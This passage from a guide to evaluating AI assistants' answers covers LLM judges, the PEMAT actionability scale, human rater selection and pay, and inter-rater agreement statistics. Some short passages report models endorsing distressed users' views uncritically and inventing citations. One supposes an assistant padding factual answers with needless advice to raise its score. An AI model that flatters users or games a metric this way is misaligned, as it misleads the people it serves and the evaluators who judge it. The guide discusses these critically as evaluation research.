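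The main cause was the source material. Only 14.3% to 19.6% of the official numbers appeared in that day's tweets, and most matches were coincidences. Of the 25 that Kumar checked by hand, only four referred to the same thing. For the machine reports, 85.4% to 90.1% of the numbers appeared in the tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches Kumar checked were genuine. The models had mostly repeated figures from their sources, and a better model couldn't have found official figures that weren't in the tweets.

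Kumar also tested the judges by marking 100 topics from the Idai reports, half from professional reports and half from machine ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The table gives Cohen's kappa between Kumar's marks and those of two of the judges.

| Judge | Kappa, professional reports | Kappa, machine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.861 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.762 | 0.470 |

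Each judge makes its own mistakes, so Gemini's good result is little evidence that Luna, the main check on the other disasters, is accurate. Testing Luna only on professional reports would also have been misleading, because it was much less accurate on machine reports. These figures are rough because each is based on about 50 marks by one person, who had also approved the list of topics.

A judge that is less accurate on one group of answers can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. The developer should therefore test every judge on answers from both A and B.

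### Making judges quote the text

A judge's score is easier to check if the judge has to quote the passage that justifies it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a scoring method with this requirement. RULERS turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, and the judge cites evidence from the text for its decisions. A program checks that evidence against the text where it can. RULERS then uses 200 human-scored examples to adjust the scores to match how people use the scale.

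The researchers removed the evidence requirement and its checks to see how much these contributed. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its agreement with human scores fell on all four sets of texts. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

| Texts | With evidence | Without evidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.024 |
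| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.025 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.020 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.052 |

The standard errors of the scores without evidence were 0.022 to 0.041, so no single fall is convincing. But all four scores fell, which suggests that the requirement helps a little. Its clearer benefit is that anyone who doubts a score can check the passage it was based on.

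These quotations come from the text the judge is scoring, so they show that an essay contains a claim but not that the claim is true. The developer could require two quotations, one of the claim in the answer and one of the supporting passage in the source. A program could confirm that both are genuine, and a person could then compare two short passages instead of searching a whole document.

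## Actionability

*Actionability* is whether a reader could tell from an answer what to do next. An answer about banning phones in schools may weigh all 20 studies fairly and still leave a head teacher with no idea how to proceed.

Actionability differs from *understandability*, which is whether the reader can follow the answer. "A fixed rate protects you if interest rates rise" is easy to understand but gives a borrower nothing to do. "Ask your lender for the early repayment fee and add it to the cost of switching" gives the borrower a first step. Actionability also differs from correctness, because clear steps can be wrong, and from effect on behaviour, because people often know what to do but don't do it.

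### The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool

Researchers who score the actionability of health advice usually use the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines material as actionable if people with different backgrounds and levels of health literacy can tell from it what they can do. The version for printed text gives separate scores for understandability (17 items) and actionability (seven items).

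| Item | What the text has to do | "Not applicable" allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Clearly identify at least one action | No |
| 21 | Address the reader directly when describing actions | No |
| 22 | Break actions into manageable, explicit steps | No |
| 23 | Provide a tool, such as a checklist, wherever one would help | No |
| 24 | Show how to do calculations | Yes, if there are none |
| 25 | Explain how to use charts or tables to take action | Yes, if there are none |
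| 26 | Use visual aids wherever they would make it easier to act | No |

The rater marks each item "agree" (1 point) or "disagree" (0 points). AHRQ instructs raters to agree only if the text meets the item nearly all the time. The score is

actionability = 100 × items met / items that apply

Suppose an assistant tells a borrower to ask what the early repayment fee is, get two quotes and compare the totals. The answer gives explicit steps but no checklist or visual aid. If the rater thinks both would help, the answer meets three of the five applicable items and scores 60%. Adding a checklist would raise the score to 80%.

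Many studies treat 70% as the pass mark, but AHRQ's form doesn't include one. PEMAT's developers used 70% to sort materials for an experiment and acknowledged that they had no empirical basis for it. The mark is also stricter for some texts than for others. If five items apply, a text can pass with four, but if only three apply, it needs all three.

### What a gain of three points means

With five applicable items, one rater can give an answer only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, so a gain of 3 points can only be an average over many ratings. With one rater scoring the 200 answers from A and the 200 from B, B would lead by 3 points if 30 of its answers each met one more item, or if six scored 100 instead of 0, and the rest scored the same. The developer should report how many answers changed and by how much, because a small improvement in many answers and a large one in a few can produce the same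 average. Whether either would matter to users depends on the minimal important difference, the smallest change they would notice or care about.

The number of applicable items can also change the score when the advice stays the same. An answer that meets four of five items gets 80%. If the assistant adds a table without explaining how to use it, item 25 applies, and the score could fall to four of six, or 67%. If the assistant explains the table, the score could rise to five of six, or 83%.

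### Scores for language models

In studies published in 2026, PEMAT results for models' health advice ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. At the high end, *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (Han, Shi and Dai, 2026) compared texts about jaw disorders written by clinicians and by four models. At the low end, *Large language models and child mortality* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to common searches about the main causes of death in young children.

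Two other studies used questions that dental patients might ask. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026) covered dentistry in general, and *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* (Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, 2026) covered eating and drinking with braces or aligners. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on esophageal cancer, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Effectiveness for Arabic Dry Mouth Patient Education* (Alsoghier, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on ten Arabic searches.

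| Study | Average used | Understandability, % | Actionability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, models | Mean | Not scored | 80.0 to 97.8 |
| Han and colleagues, clinicians | Mean | Not scored | 46.7 |
| Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan | Mean | 96.3 to 100 | 65.8 to 99.6 |
| Ispir and colleagues | Mean | 75.5 to 78.8 | 73.9 to 79.3 |
| Alsoghier | Mean | 89.7 | 72 |
| Hang and colleagues | Median | 67 to 85.5 | 50 to 67 |
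| Yang and colleagues | Median | 69 to 77 | 0 to 20 |

Alsoghier reports a mean actionability of 80%, but the study's individual scores, six answers at 80% and four at 60%, average 72%.

In several of these studies, the models wrote clearly but were much less helpful in telling readers what to do. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan found a median understandability of 100% for all four chatbots, while their mean actionability scores spanned 34 points. A single score for "helpfulness" would hide this difference.

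The gap between models and clinicians in the jaw study is less impressive than it looks, because Han and colleagues told the models to write step-by-step instructions that patients could act on, but told the clinicians only to write what they thought best for patients. They acknowledge that this may have contributed to the gap. When the same clinicians revised drafts by Claude Opus 4.6, the texts still scored 95.6% for actionability. Their rating for accuracy and completeness rose from 3.23 to 4.49 out of 5, which was about the same as the rating for texts the clinicians wrote from scratch.

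### Questions and prompts

Some of the lowest scores were for answers to questions that hardly called for action. Yang and colleagues took 25 popular searches from Google Trends, including "Birth asphyxia meaning" and "When is world prematurity day". A good reply to either could be a single sentence with no advice, which would score near zero on PEMAT. The answers also came from models available in September 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models advise worried parents.

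Topic can matter more than the choice of model. In the orthodontic study, the free version of ChatGPT averaged 43.8% on questions about sticky and chewy foods and 95.8% on questions about eating and drinking with aligners. The same two raters scored all the answers, which came from the same day. That 52-point difference is larger than the overall gap between the best and worst chatbots, though each topic had only eight questions. ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, scored at least 97.9% on every topic.

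The wording of the prompt also affects actionability. When Han and colleagues asked Claude to be concise and objective, its actionability fell, although they tried this on only three topics. Alsoghier entered "causes of dry mouth" in two Arabic spellings and got answers that scored 80% and 60%. Each spelling got only one answer, so randomness in the model could explain the difference.

### Different versions of the scale

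The form doesn't allow "not applicable" for visual aids, and Alsoghier failed all ten answers on that item. Since only five items applied to each answer, none could score above 80%.

Han and colleagues used the scale differently. In their published examples, they marked the last three items, including visual aids, as not applicable, and used the fourth item for safety warnings instead of tools such as checklists. Their averages are consistent with counting only three items. DeepSeek-V2's 97.8% equals the mean of 14 texts at 100% and one at 67%, and Claude's 95.6% equals the mean of 13 texts at 100% and two at 67%. If only three items counted, the 2.2-point gap between the two models comes from one item in one text.

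Ispir and colleagues scored the same answers twice, first with a checklist that always divided by the same number of items, then by the standard rules. The standard rules lowered the models' mean actionability by 14.5 to 16.1 points, about three times the gap between the best and worst models. The same pairs of models differed significantly under both sets of rules. Nonstandard scoring may therefore do little harm to comparisons within one study, but it can easily invalidate comparisons between studies.

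Other researchers have changed the scale. *Benchmarking the readability, quality, and educational suitability of large language models* describes a Chinese version with eight actionability items and a combined total from 0 to 24. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI*, a study of materials on heart disease, gives a formula that divides by the total number of items. Taken literally, this formula counts items that don't apply, so an answer that met four of five applicable items would score 4/7, or 57%, instead of 80%.

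### Disagreement between raters

Raters can disagree about the same text even when the items are simple agree/disagree ones. In *How Successful Is AI in Developing Postsurgical Wound Care Education Material?*, ten experts rated AI-written advice on wound care after surgery and gave it an average of 90.2% for actionability, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

Han and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC) and report 0.941 for a single rater. Ispir and colleagues report 0.709 for the average of three raters, which implies about 0.45 for one. The raters in Han's jaw study may have been more consistent, but their task was also easier because the texts differed more. Average scores ranged from 16.7% for unedited originals to near 100% for models' texts, whereas the averages for the dental chatbots in Ispir's study were all within six points of each other.

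Yang and colleagues report only that their four raters' scores did not differ significantly. That would be true of two raters who gave the same average score but disagreed about every answer.

Raters can disagree even about the most basic item, whether a text clearly identifies an action. In tests of PEMAT's final version, two raters agreed on this item 74% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.35, the lowest for any actionability item. PEMAT's developers dropped other items that scored below 0.40 but kept this one because it was so important in theory.

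Nobody can tell from these studies how much of the range from almost 0 to almost 100% comes from each cause, because the questions, models, raters and scoring rules all differed between studies. Having one group of raters rescore the published answers under the same rules could reveal more. Hang and colleagues have released their answers, as have Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan.

### Clear steps in the wrong direction

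Suppose a patient with braces asks what to do after a fizzy drink, and an assistant replies, "Brush your teeth straight away for two minutes, then rinse." The reply names an action, addresses the reader and gives explicit steps. But the advice in Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan's reference answers is to rinse with water and wait before brushing, because the drink is acidic.

PEMAT can't detect this error. AHRQ says the tool doesn't assess accuracy and instructs raters not to use what they already know about the subject. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan therefore judged harm separately. They found potentially harmful advice or omissions in three of 40 answers from free ChatGPT, two from free Gemini, one from Gemini Pro and none from ChatGPT Plus.

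A wrong answer may do more damage when it is actionable, because a reader can follow it without asking anyone. The developer of A and B averages actionability with three other criteria, none of which directly measures whether the recommendation is safe. It would be better to have a specialist check safety first, and to give credit for actionability only if the recommendation is sound.

### When the best answer is to wait

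Sometimes the best advice is to do nothing yet. For example, a borrower whose fixed rate lasts another year may have no reason to choose a new deal today. AHRQ counts any recommended behaviour or instruction as an action, so "wait until March, then get three quotes" can score well. "You don't need to do anything" may be equally correct, but a strict rater could fail it on the first three items.

Purely factual questions have the same problem, and an assistant can raise its score on them by adding advice nobody needs. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts ask only for a fact, and B ends each of those answers with "talk to your bank about this". If that makes each answer meet two more of the five items, each gains 40 points, and B's average across all 200 prompts rises by 4 points. The developer could prevent this by deciding in advance which prompts call for action and leaving the rest out of the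 actionability score.

### Advice for experts and beginners

A mortgage broker can act on the answer "Compare the tracker with the fix on total cost, net of the ERC." A first-time borrower may not know that a tracker is a loan whose rate follows a published rate, or that ERC stands for early repayment charge. The broker might therefore score the answer 5 out of 5 for actionability, while the borrower might score it 1.

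Public health leaflets have to work for people with varying levels of health literacy, so under AHRQ's definition the beginner's rating is the one that counts. In a product for brokers, the beginner's rating would be irrelevant. As with coherence, the scoring instructions should name the intended reader. They should also remind raters who know the subject well not to fill in missing steps from their own knowledge.

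### Business advice and peer review

Most of PEMAT's actionability items would work outside medicine. Business advice, for example, can name an action, break it into steps and include a budget template. But the items don't cover whether the reader has the money, time or authority to follow the advice. "Hire a sales manager by June" is explicit but useless to a sole trader who can't afford one. A general rubric could ask raters whether the reader could take the first step with the resources described in the prompt, and whether the answer explains how to recognize when to change the plan.

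For some kinds of advice, an evaluator can observe the result instead of asking raters to predict it. If an assistant gives feedback to a peer reviewer, an editor can compare the review before and after the feedback and count the suggestions the reviewer adopted. Interpreting the count would take some judgement, because people readily accept trivial corrections and may ignore a difficult suggestion that would improve the review more.

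### Whether people act on the advice

PEMAT's developers tested whether actionability scores reflect how much people learn from the materials. They gave 47 US adults leaflets and videos about colonoscopies and inhalers, then asked questions about the content and what to do. People answered 76% of the questions correctly with materials that had scored well for actionability and 63% with those that had scored poorly. They also rated the high-scoring materials easier to act on, at 8.9 out of 10 compared with 7.7. The correlation with comprehension was 0.87 for actionability scores and 0.12 for understandability scores.

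This result is encouraging for the actionability scale, but the test used only 12 materials, and all the participants had adequate health literacy and could look back at the material while answering. The test measured whether they knew what to do, and nobody followed up to see whether they booked a colonoscopy or used an inhaler properly.

The 2026 studies of models' answers don't fill this gap. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan note that they didn't measure patients' comprehension or behaviour, and Han and colleagues call for a randomised trial of clinical outcomes. AHRQ warns that high-scoring material may not work for a particular group of patients, and recommends testing it with some of them.

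The developer of A and B could start with a small test of this kind. People with a real decision to make would each read an answer from A or B, chosen at random, and write down what they planned to do next. A month later, the developer would ask what they had done. If B's readers named a next step more often than A's but were no more likely to have taken it, B's answers would be more actionable without changing what people did.

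## Choosing human raters

The comparison of A and B needs two raters for every answer. The developer could recruit four kinds of people:

- *Domain experts*, such as mortgage brokers or teachers, work in the subject. Their scores represent the standards of a profession.
- *Trained annotators* learn to apply the rubric and may know little about the subject. Their scores represent the standards of whoever wrote the rubric.
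- *Crowd workers* do short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific. Their scores represent, at best, a general reader.
- *Users* have the need that the assistant should meet, such as a mortgage to choose. Their scores represent the people the answer is for.

Different groups of raters can rank the same two answers differently without anyone making a mistake, so the developer should decide whose judgement the score will represent before recruiting raters.

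### What experts and lay readers notice

Three experts and five crowd workers rated each of the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval, a 2021 dataset, on four criteria, including coherence and fluency. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. On fluency, the crowd's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was −0.39, worse than chance. If the raters of A and B worked like this crowd, the developer would get four scores that mostly reflected a single overall impression.

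Crowd workers can also give higher scores than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings on 21 components of empathy. The crowd's average was higher on 18, and the median agreement between the groups was only 0.33. If generosity raised the scores of A and B equally, the comparison would be unaffected, unless so many scores reached the top of the scale that good and excellent answers looked the same.

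In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay readers notice when an assistant endorses a distressed person's view of events. GPT-5.6 Luna replied to each of 30 Reddit posts three times, in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Two clinically trained experts scored 60 of the 90 replies, and 94 US adults scored all 90 with a simplified version of the same rubric. By majority vote, the lay raters found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%). Because both experts had marked them, the instances the lay raters missed were probably fairly clear.

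Their helpfulness ratings didn't reveal the problem either. The three styles averaged between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4, although in a larger set of replies, the friend style endorsed people's views more than the therapist style did. Endorsement isn't always bad, since the person may be right, but helpfulness ratings aren't a reliable way to monitor it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people read the same 90 answers to medical questions. The physicians' scores separated the three models, while the lay people rated all three about equally favourably. However, the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated actionability, ease of understanding and trustworthiness. The models may have been equally easy to understand, so this is weak evidence that lay people are worse than physicians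 at judging the same quality. For one model, ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

Users can spot obstacles that experts cannot know about. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use technology to track or harass them. Experts judged 81% of the answers from four older models to be ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. The researchers also asked 114 survivors of such abuse how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. Depending on the model, the survivors were at least "somewhat confident" in 72% to nearly 90% of their ratings. Survivors gave no better ratings to the answers that experts considered perfect than to the others, though there were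 only 22 perfect answers.

The survivors' comments were more informative than their confidence. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard for someone whose spouse pays the bills, and could start an argument about why they wanted it. The experts in Prakash and colleagues' study had also warned that some steps could provoke an abuser, so the paper goes too far in maintaining that experts can't judge actionability. But experts can't learn details such as who pays the phone bill from a short question.

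Experts miss some errors even within their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts overlooked invented citations. The researchers suspect that the experts had too little time to check the references and didn't know that models often invent them.

### Raters for each quality

These results suggest dividing the work between groups.

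| What to judge | Suitable raters |
|---|---|
| Whether the text is easy to follow | Users or crowd workers |
| Whether each step follows | Trained annotators, with experts for technical steps |
| Whether the stated confidence fits the evidence | Experts |
| Whether a source supports a claim | Trained annotators |
| Whether the answer weighs the evidence fairly | Experts |
| Whether the advice is clear and feasible | Users |
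| Whether the advice is safe | Experts |

The answer about phone bans cited eight favourable studies and omitted 12 that found no change. A head teacher could say whether its advice was clear enough to act on, but only someone who knew about the omitted studies, or had time to look for them, could say that it treated the evidence unfairly. Lay readers are also poor judges of calibration, partly because a confident tone makes an answer seem more trustworthy.

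If different groups score different criteria, the average of the four scores does not represent any one group's judgement, so the developer should report the score for each criterion as well as the average.

### What raters cost

Published rates of pay vary widely, partly because the tasks do.

In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions about Chinese law, three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions. Each expert received about $1.50 per question, or roughly 25 cents per answer, and the total was about $221. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports, and earned an average of $31 an hour.

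| Study | Raters | Approximate pay per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Legal experts | $0.25 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Abuse survivors | $0.70 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Mostly computer scientists | $8 |

With two raters for each of the 400 answers from A and B, these rates would give totals of about $200, $560 and $6,400.

The lowest figure, $1.50, may be too low for careful work. The legal rubrics average 19 criteria, so raters made about 114 yes/no decisions for that amount. At $15 an hour, $1.50 pays for six minutes of work.

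Scoring was also a small part of the cost of the legal benchmark. Three experts worked on each question's reference answer and rubric, and each expert was paid $44 to $74 per question. The total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or $177 per question.

Finding suitable raters can also be expensive. Prakash and colleagues paid 1,133 people $0.40 each to complete a screening survey, about $453 in total. They then paid the 114 who passed $3.50 each for their ratings, a total of $399.

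Replacing one expert with several cheaper raters doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing. The lay raters missed 40% of the endorsements even though they voted in groups of about three.

### What raters know about the system

People's ratings can also depend on what they have heard about a system. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 US adults from Prolific. Each person saw a page giving a model's name, release year and ability scores, then used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The page was accurate for 54 people, described a stronger model for another 54 (the "oversold" group) and a weaker one for the remaining 54 (the "undersold" group).

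Everyone then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer about a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials. They rated the model before and after these tasks. The average ratings before use were:

| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold | Gap between oversold and undersold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
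| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

After the tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. By design, the oversold group had weaker models on average than the undersold group, so the remaining gap was in the opposite direction to the difference in the models' real abilities.

A model judge scored the work that people produced. Work quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up the three tiers of model strength. It rose by 0.14 standard deviations for each step in the model's description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

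The quality of people's work hardly predicted how their ratings of the model changed. The correlations were −0.01 for ratings of its usefulness and 0.11 for ratings of its intelligence. These changes correlated much more strongly with whether the model had met people's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with the change in their confidence at doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36).

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. The gaps of 0.43 and 0.66 were measured before anyone had used the model, when people had only the description to judge by. The quality scores were also noisy. The judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. Performance may therefore have influenced people's ratings more than the results suggest.

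The result still matters for A and B. The initial gap of 0.25 on the five-level scale equals 6.25 points out of 100. If a third of that gap remained when raters knew that B was the new version, that third would account for B's whole lead.

### A procedure for A and B

The developer could organise the rating in seven steps:

1. Test applicants on a few answers with planted faults. Asking whether they are experts may not be enough. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret "they", crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time and those who didn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students, for whom English was a second language, got 80.8%. When recruiting users, the developer should ask about their experiences without revealing which ones qualify. The screening survey for abuse survivors asked about bad experiences with technology and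 never mentioned abuse by a partner.

2. Train the raters on *anchor examples*, which are answers with agreed scores and an explanation of each score. These should cover every level of the scale and come from outside the 400 answers. Chen and colleagues had their experts agree on standards for eight common situations, such as a question that lacks key facts, before writing any rubrics. Users who rate actionability need clear instructions but no anchors, because the developer wants their own reactions.

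3. Hide which version wrote each answer, and remove any formatting that gives it away. Raters may still recognise a style. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study identified the friend, therapist or default style 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. The developer can ask raters at the end to guess which answers came from B. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

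4. Randomise the order. The second answer to a question may seem less useful because the rater has just learned the main points from the first. Half the time A's answer should come first, with other prompts in between.

5. Overlap the assignments. With ten raters, each could score both versions' answers to 40 prompts, which gives every answer two raters. A strict rater then lowers A and B equally. If someone who scores half a level low saw only B's answers, those answers would lose 12.5 points each. The developer should also vary who shares prompts with whom. Ten people form 45 pairs, so each pair would share four or five prompts, and a rater with unusual standards would stand out from all the others.

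6. Limit the workload. Each rater would have 80 answers, which at five minutes each is almost seven hours' work, so it should be spread over several days. Repeating a few answers near the end would show whether a rater's standards had drifted.

7. Save every score before the raters discuss anything. Discussion can reveal an ambiguous criterion, but it can also lead a junior rater to give way to a senior one. Agreement should be calculated from the original scores, and the developer should keep these alongside any revised ones.

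### When qualified raters disagree

Raters disagree even when the procedure is good. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports, with the source hidden and the order randomised. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts agreed 55% of the time. Evaluators dispute whether to average out such disagreement as error or keep it as information about differing standards.

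The best argument for averaging is that raters make mistakes unrelated to the answer. They skim a paragraph, forget a criterion or become stricter as they tire, and averaging independent scores reduces the effect of these mistakes. Chi and colleagues averaged their two experts' scores for this reason. If evaluators treated every disagreement as a difference in standards, they could never call a rating wrong and would have little reason to train raters. The developer also has to choose between A and B, which is easier with one result.

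The best argument for keeping raters' disagreement is that the average may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose four people rate the actionability of the advice to get a separate phone plan. The two who live alone give it a 5, and the two whose partners control the money give it a 1. The average is 3, but none of them finds the advice moderately easy to follow. Prakash and colleagues found poor agreement among survivors and attributed it to differences like these. Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ. In the experiment on descriptions of models, human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.39 for the images, which had a target to match, but only 0.23 for the funny phrases.

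Raters may disagree because they hold different standards or because some of them rate carelessly. To tell which, the developer could ask raters to give a reason for each score and to rescore some answers a week later. If a rater's scores change, much of the disagreement is probably noise. A rater who gives the same low score for the same reason is probably applying a standard, but could also be misunderstanding the rubric in the same way both times.

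Some evaluators count only the cases on which experts agree. When Hwang and colleagues did this, the correlation between a benchmark's scores and experts' rankings of individual reports rose from 0.25 to 0.36. The benchmark looks more accurate on those cases, but the higher correlation leaves out the contested ones, where users may also want different things.

I would average scores within a group that shares a purpose and report the groups separately.

 

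Suppose half the raters are first-time borrowers, who put B six points ahead, and half are brokers, who put A two points ahead. Averaging the two groups gives B its two-point lead. If three quarters of the raters had been brokers with the same opinions, A and B would have tied. The mix of raters therefore affects the result as the weights in a rubric do, and the developer should choose that mix before seeing any scores.

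## Measuring agreement between raters

The developer now has two people's scores for each of the 400 answers from A and B, and wants to know whether another two people would have given similar scores. The usual evidence is an agreement coefficient, a number that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Several coefficients are common, and the same ratings can show good agreement on one and poor agreement on another.

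### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

percent agreement = answers that got the same label from both raters / all answers

It is easy to understand and easy to check. Its main fault is that raters agree partly by luck.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck when two raters sort the same answers into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

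Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. If each rater passes half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Raters who agree on 86% of answers then have a kappa of (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72. Kappa is 0 at chance level and negative below it.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. These raters disagree on 14% of answers and would disagree on 50% by chance. They therefore disagree 28% as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

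### When most answers pass

Kappa's main fault is that it can be very low when one label is much more common than the other, even if the raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers pass or fail and disagree on 14. The table compares raters who each pass half the answers with raters who each pass 90%.

| | Each passes 50% | Each passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 43 | 83 |
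| Both fail the answer | 43 | 3 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Raters who pass 90% of answers at random agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves little room for agreement above chance. In an extreme case from *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is 0 whenever only one rater gives every item the same label, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. The raters agreed on all 14 models for another attribute, and the study also reports 0.00 there, although kappa is undefined (0 / 0) when both raters give every item the same label.

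The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently, with a formula that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out:

chance agreement = sum over labels of (share × (1 − share)) / (number of labels − 1)

Here, a label's share is how often the raters use it on average. If they pass 90% of answers, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.83. This form of chance agreement cannot exceed 50%, so AC1 stays high when labels are skewed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 also varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

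But AC1 can be high even when raters have no skill. Two raters who each passed 90% of the answers at random would agree 82% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.78. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites a warning that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa, so it estimates something else and isn't a corrected version of kappa.

Reporting agreement on each label separately is more direct. For fails, this is the number of answers both raters failed, divided by the average number each failed. In the skewed example it is 3/10, or 30%, while agreement on passes is 83/90, or 92%. The low kappa therefore matters to a developer who wants to find bad answers, because the raters mostly disagree about which ones are bad. Someone who only wants to know how often switching raters would change the verdict can use the overall agreement of 86%. If the developer publishes the counts, readers can calculate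 whichever figure they need.

### Agreement on a graded scale

On the developer's scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as just as bad a mismatch as a 1 and a 5. *Weighted kappa* counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of levels between the two scores. Quadratic weights square that number, so a four-level disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-level disagreement.

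Weighted kappa suits two raters who use ordered levels. Its main fault is that the result depends on the weights, and quadratic weights barely penalize small disagreements. In the study of geospatial models, the raters' disagreements about ease of access were all between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912. Nearly ignoring one-level disagreements is reasonable if one level hardly matters, but B's whole lead over A amounts to raising 8% of ratings by one level. Quadratic kappa could therefore make the ratings look more than precise enough for this comparison.

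*Krippendorff's alpha* also compares observed disagreement with chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and can handle categories, ordered levels or numbers. This would suit the developer if ten raters each scored 40 of the 200 prompts. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that its interpretation depends on how the researcher measures the distance between two labels. Skewed labels also lower it, much as they lower kappa. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters who label everything, but this isn't quite right. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that alpha assumes both raters have the same pass rate and includes a small correction for sample size.

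The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + unwanted variance)

The ICC is the variance between answers divided by the total variance, which also includes unwanted variance from differences between raters and from random error. Its main fault is that it depends on which answers the raters score. If the variance between answers and the unwanted variance are both 0.5, the ICC is 0.50. If the developer then adds terrible answers that raise the variance between answers to 2, the ICC rises to 0.80, though the raters are no more careful than before. If models A and B both give good answers to nearly every prompt, even excellent raters may get a low ICC.

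### Raters who differ in strictness

Raters can agree about which answers are better and still give different scores. For example, one rater might give four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, while a stricter rater gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.71 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
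| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

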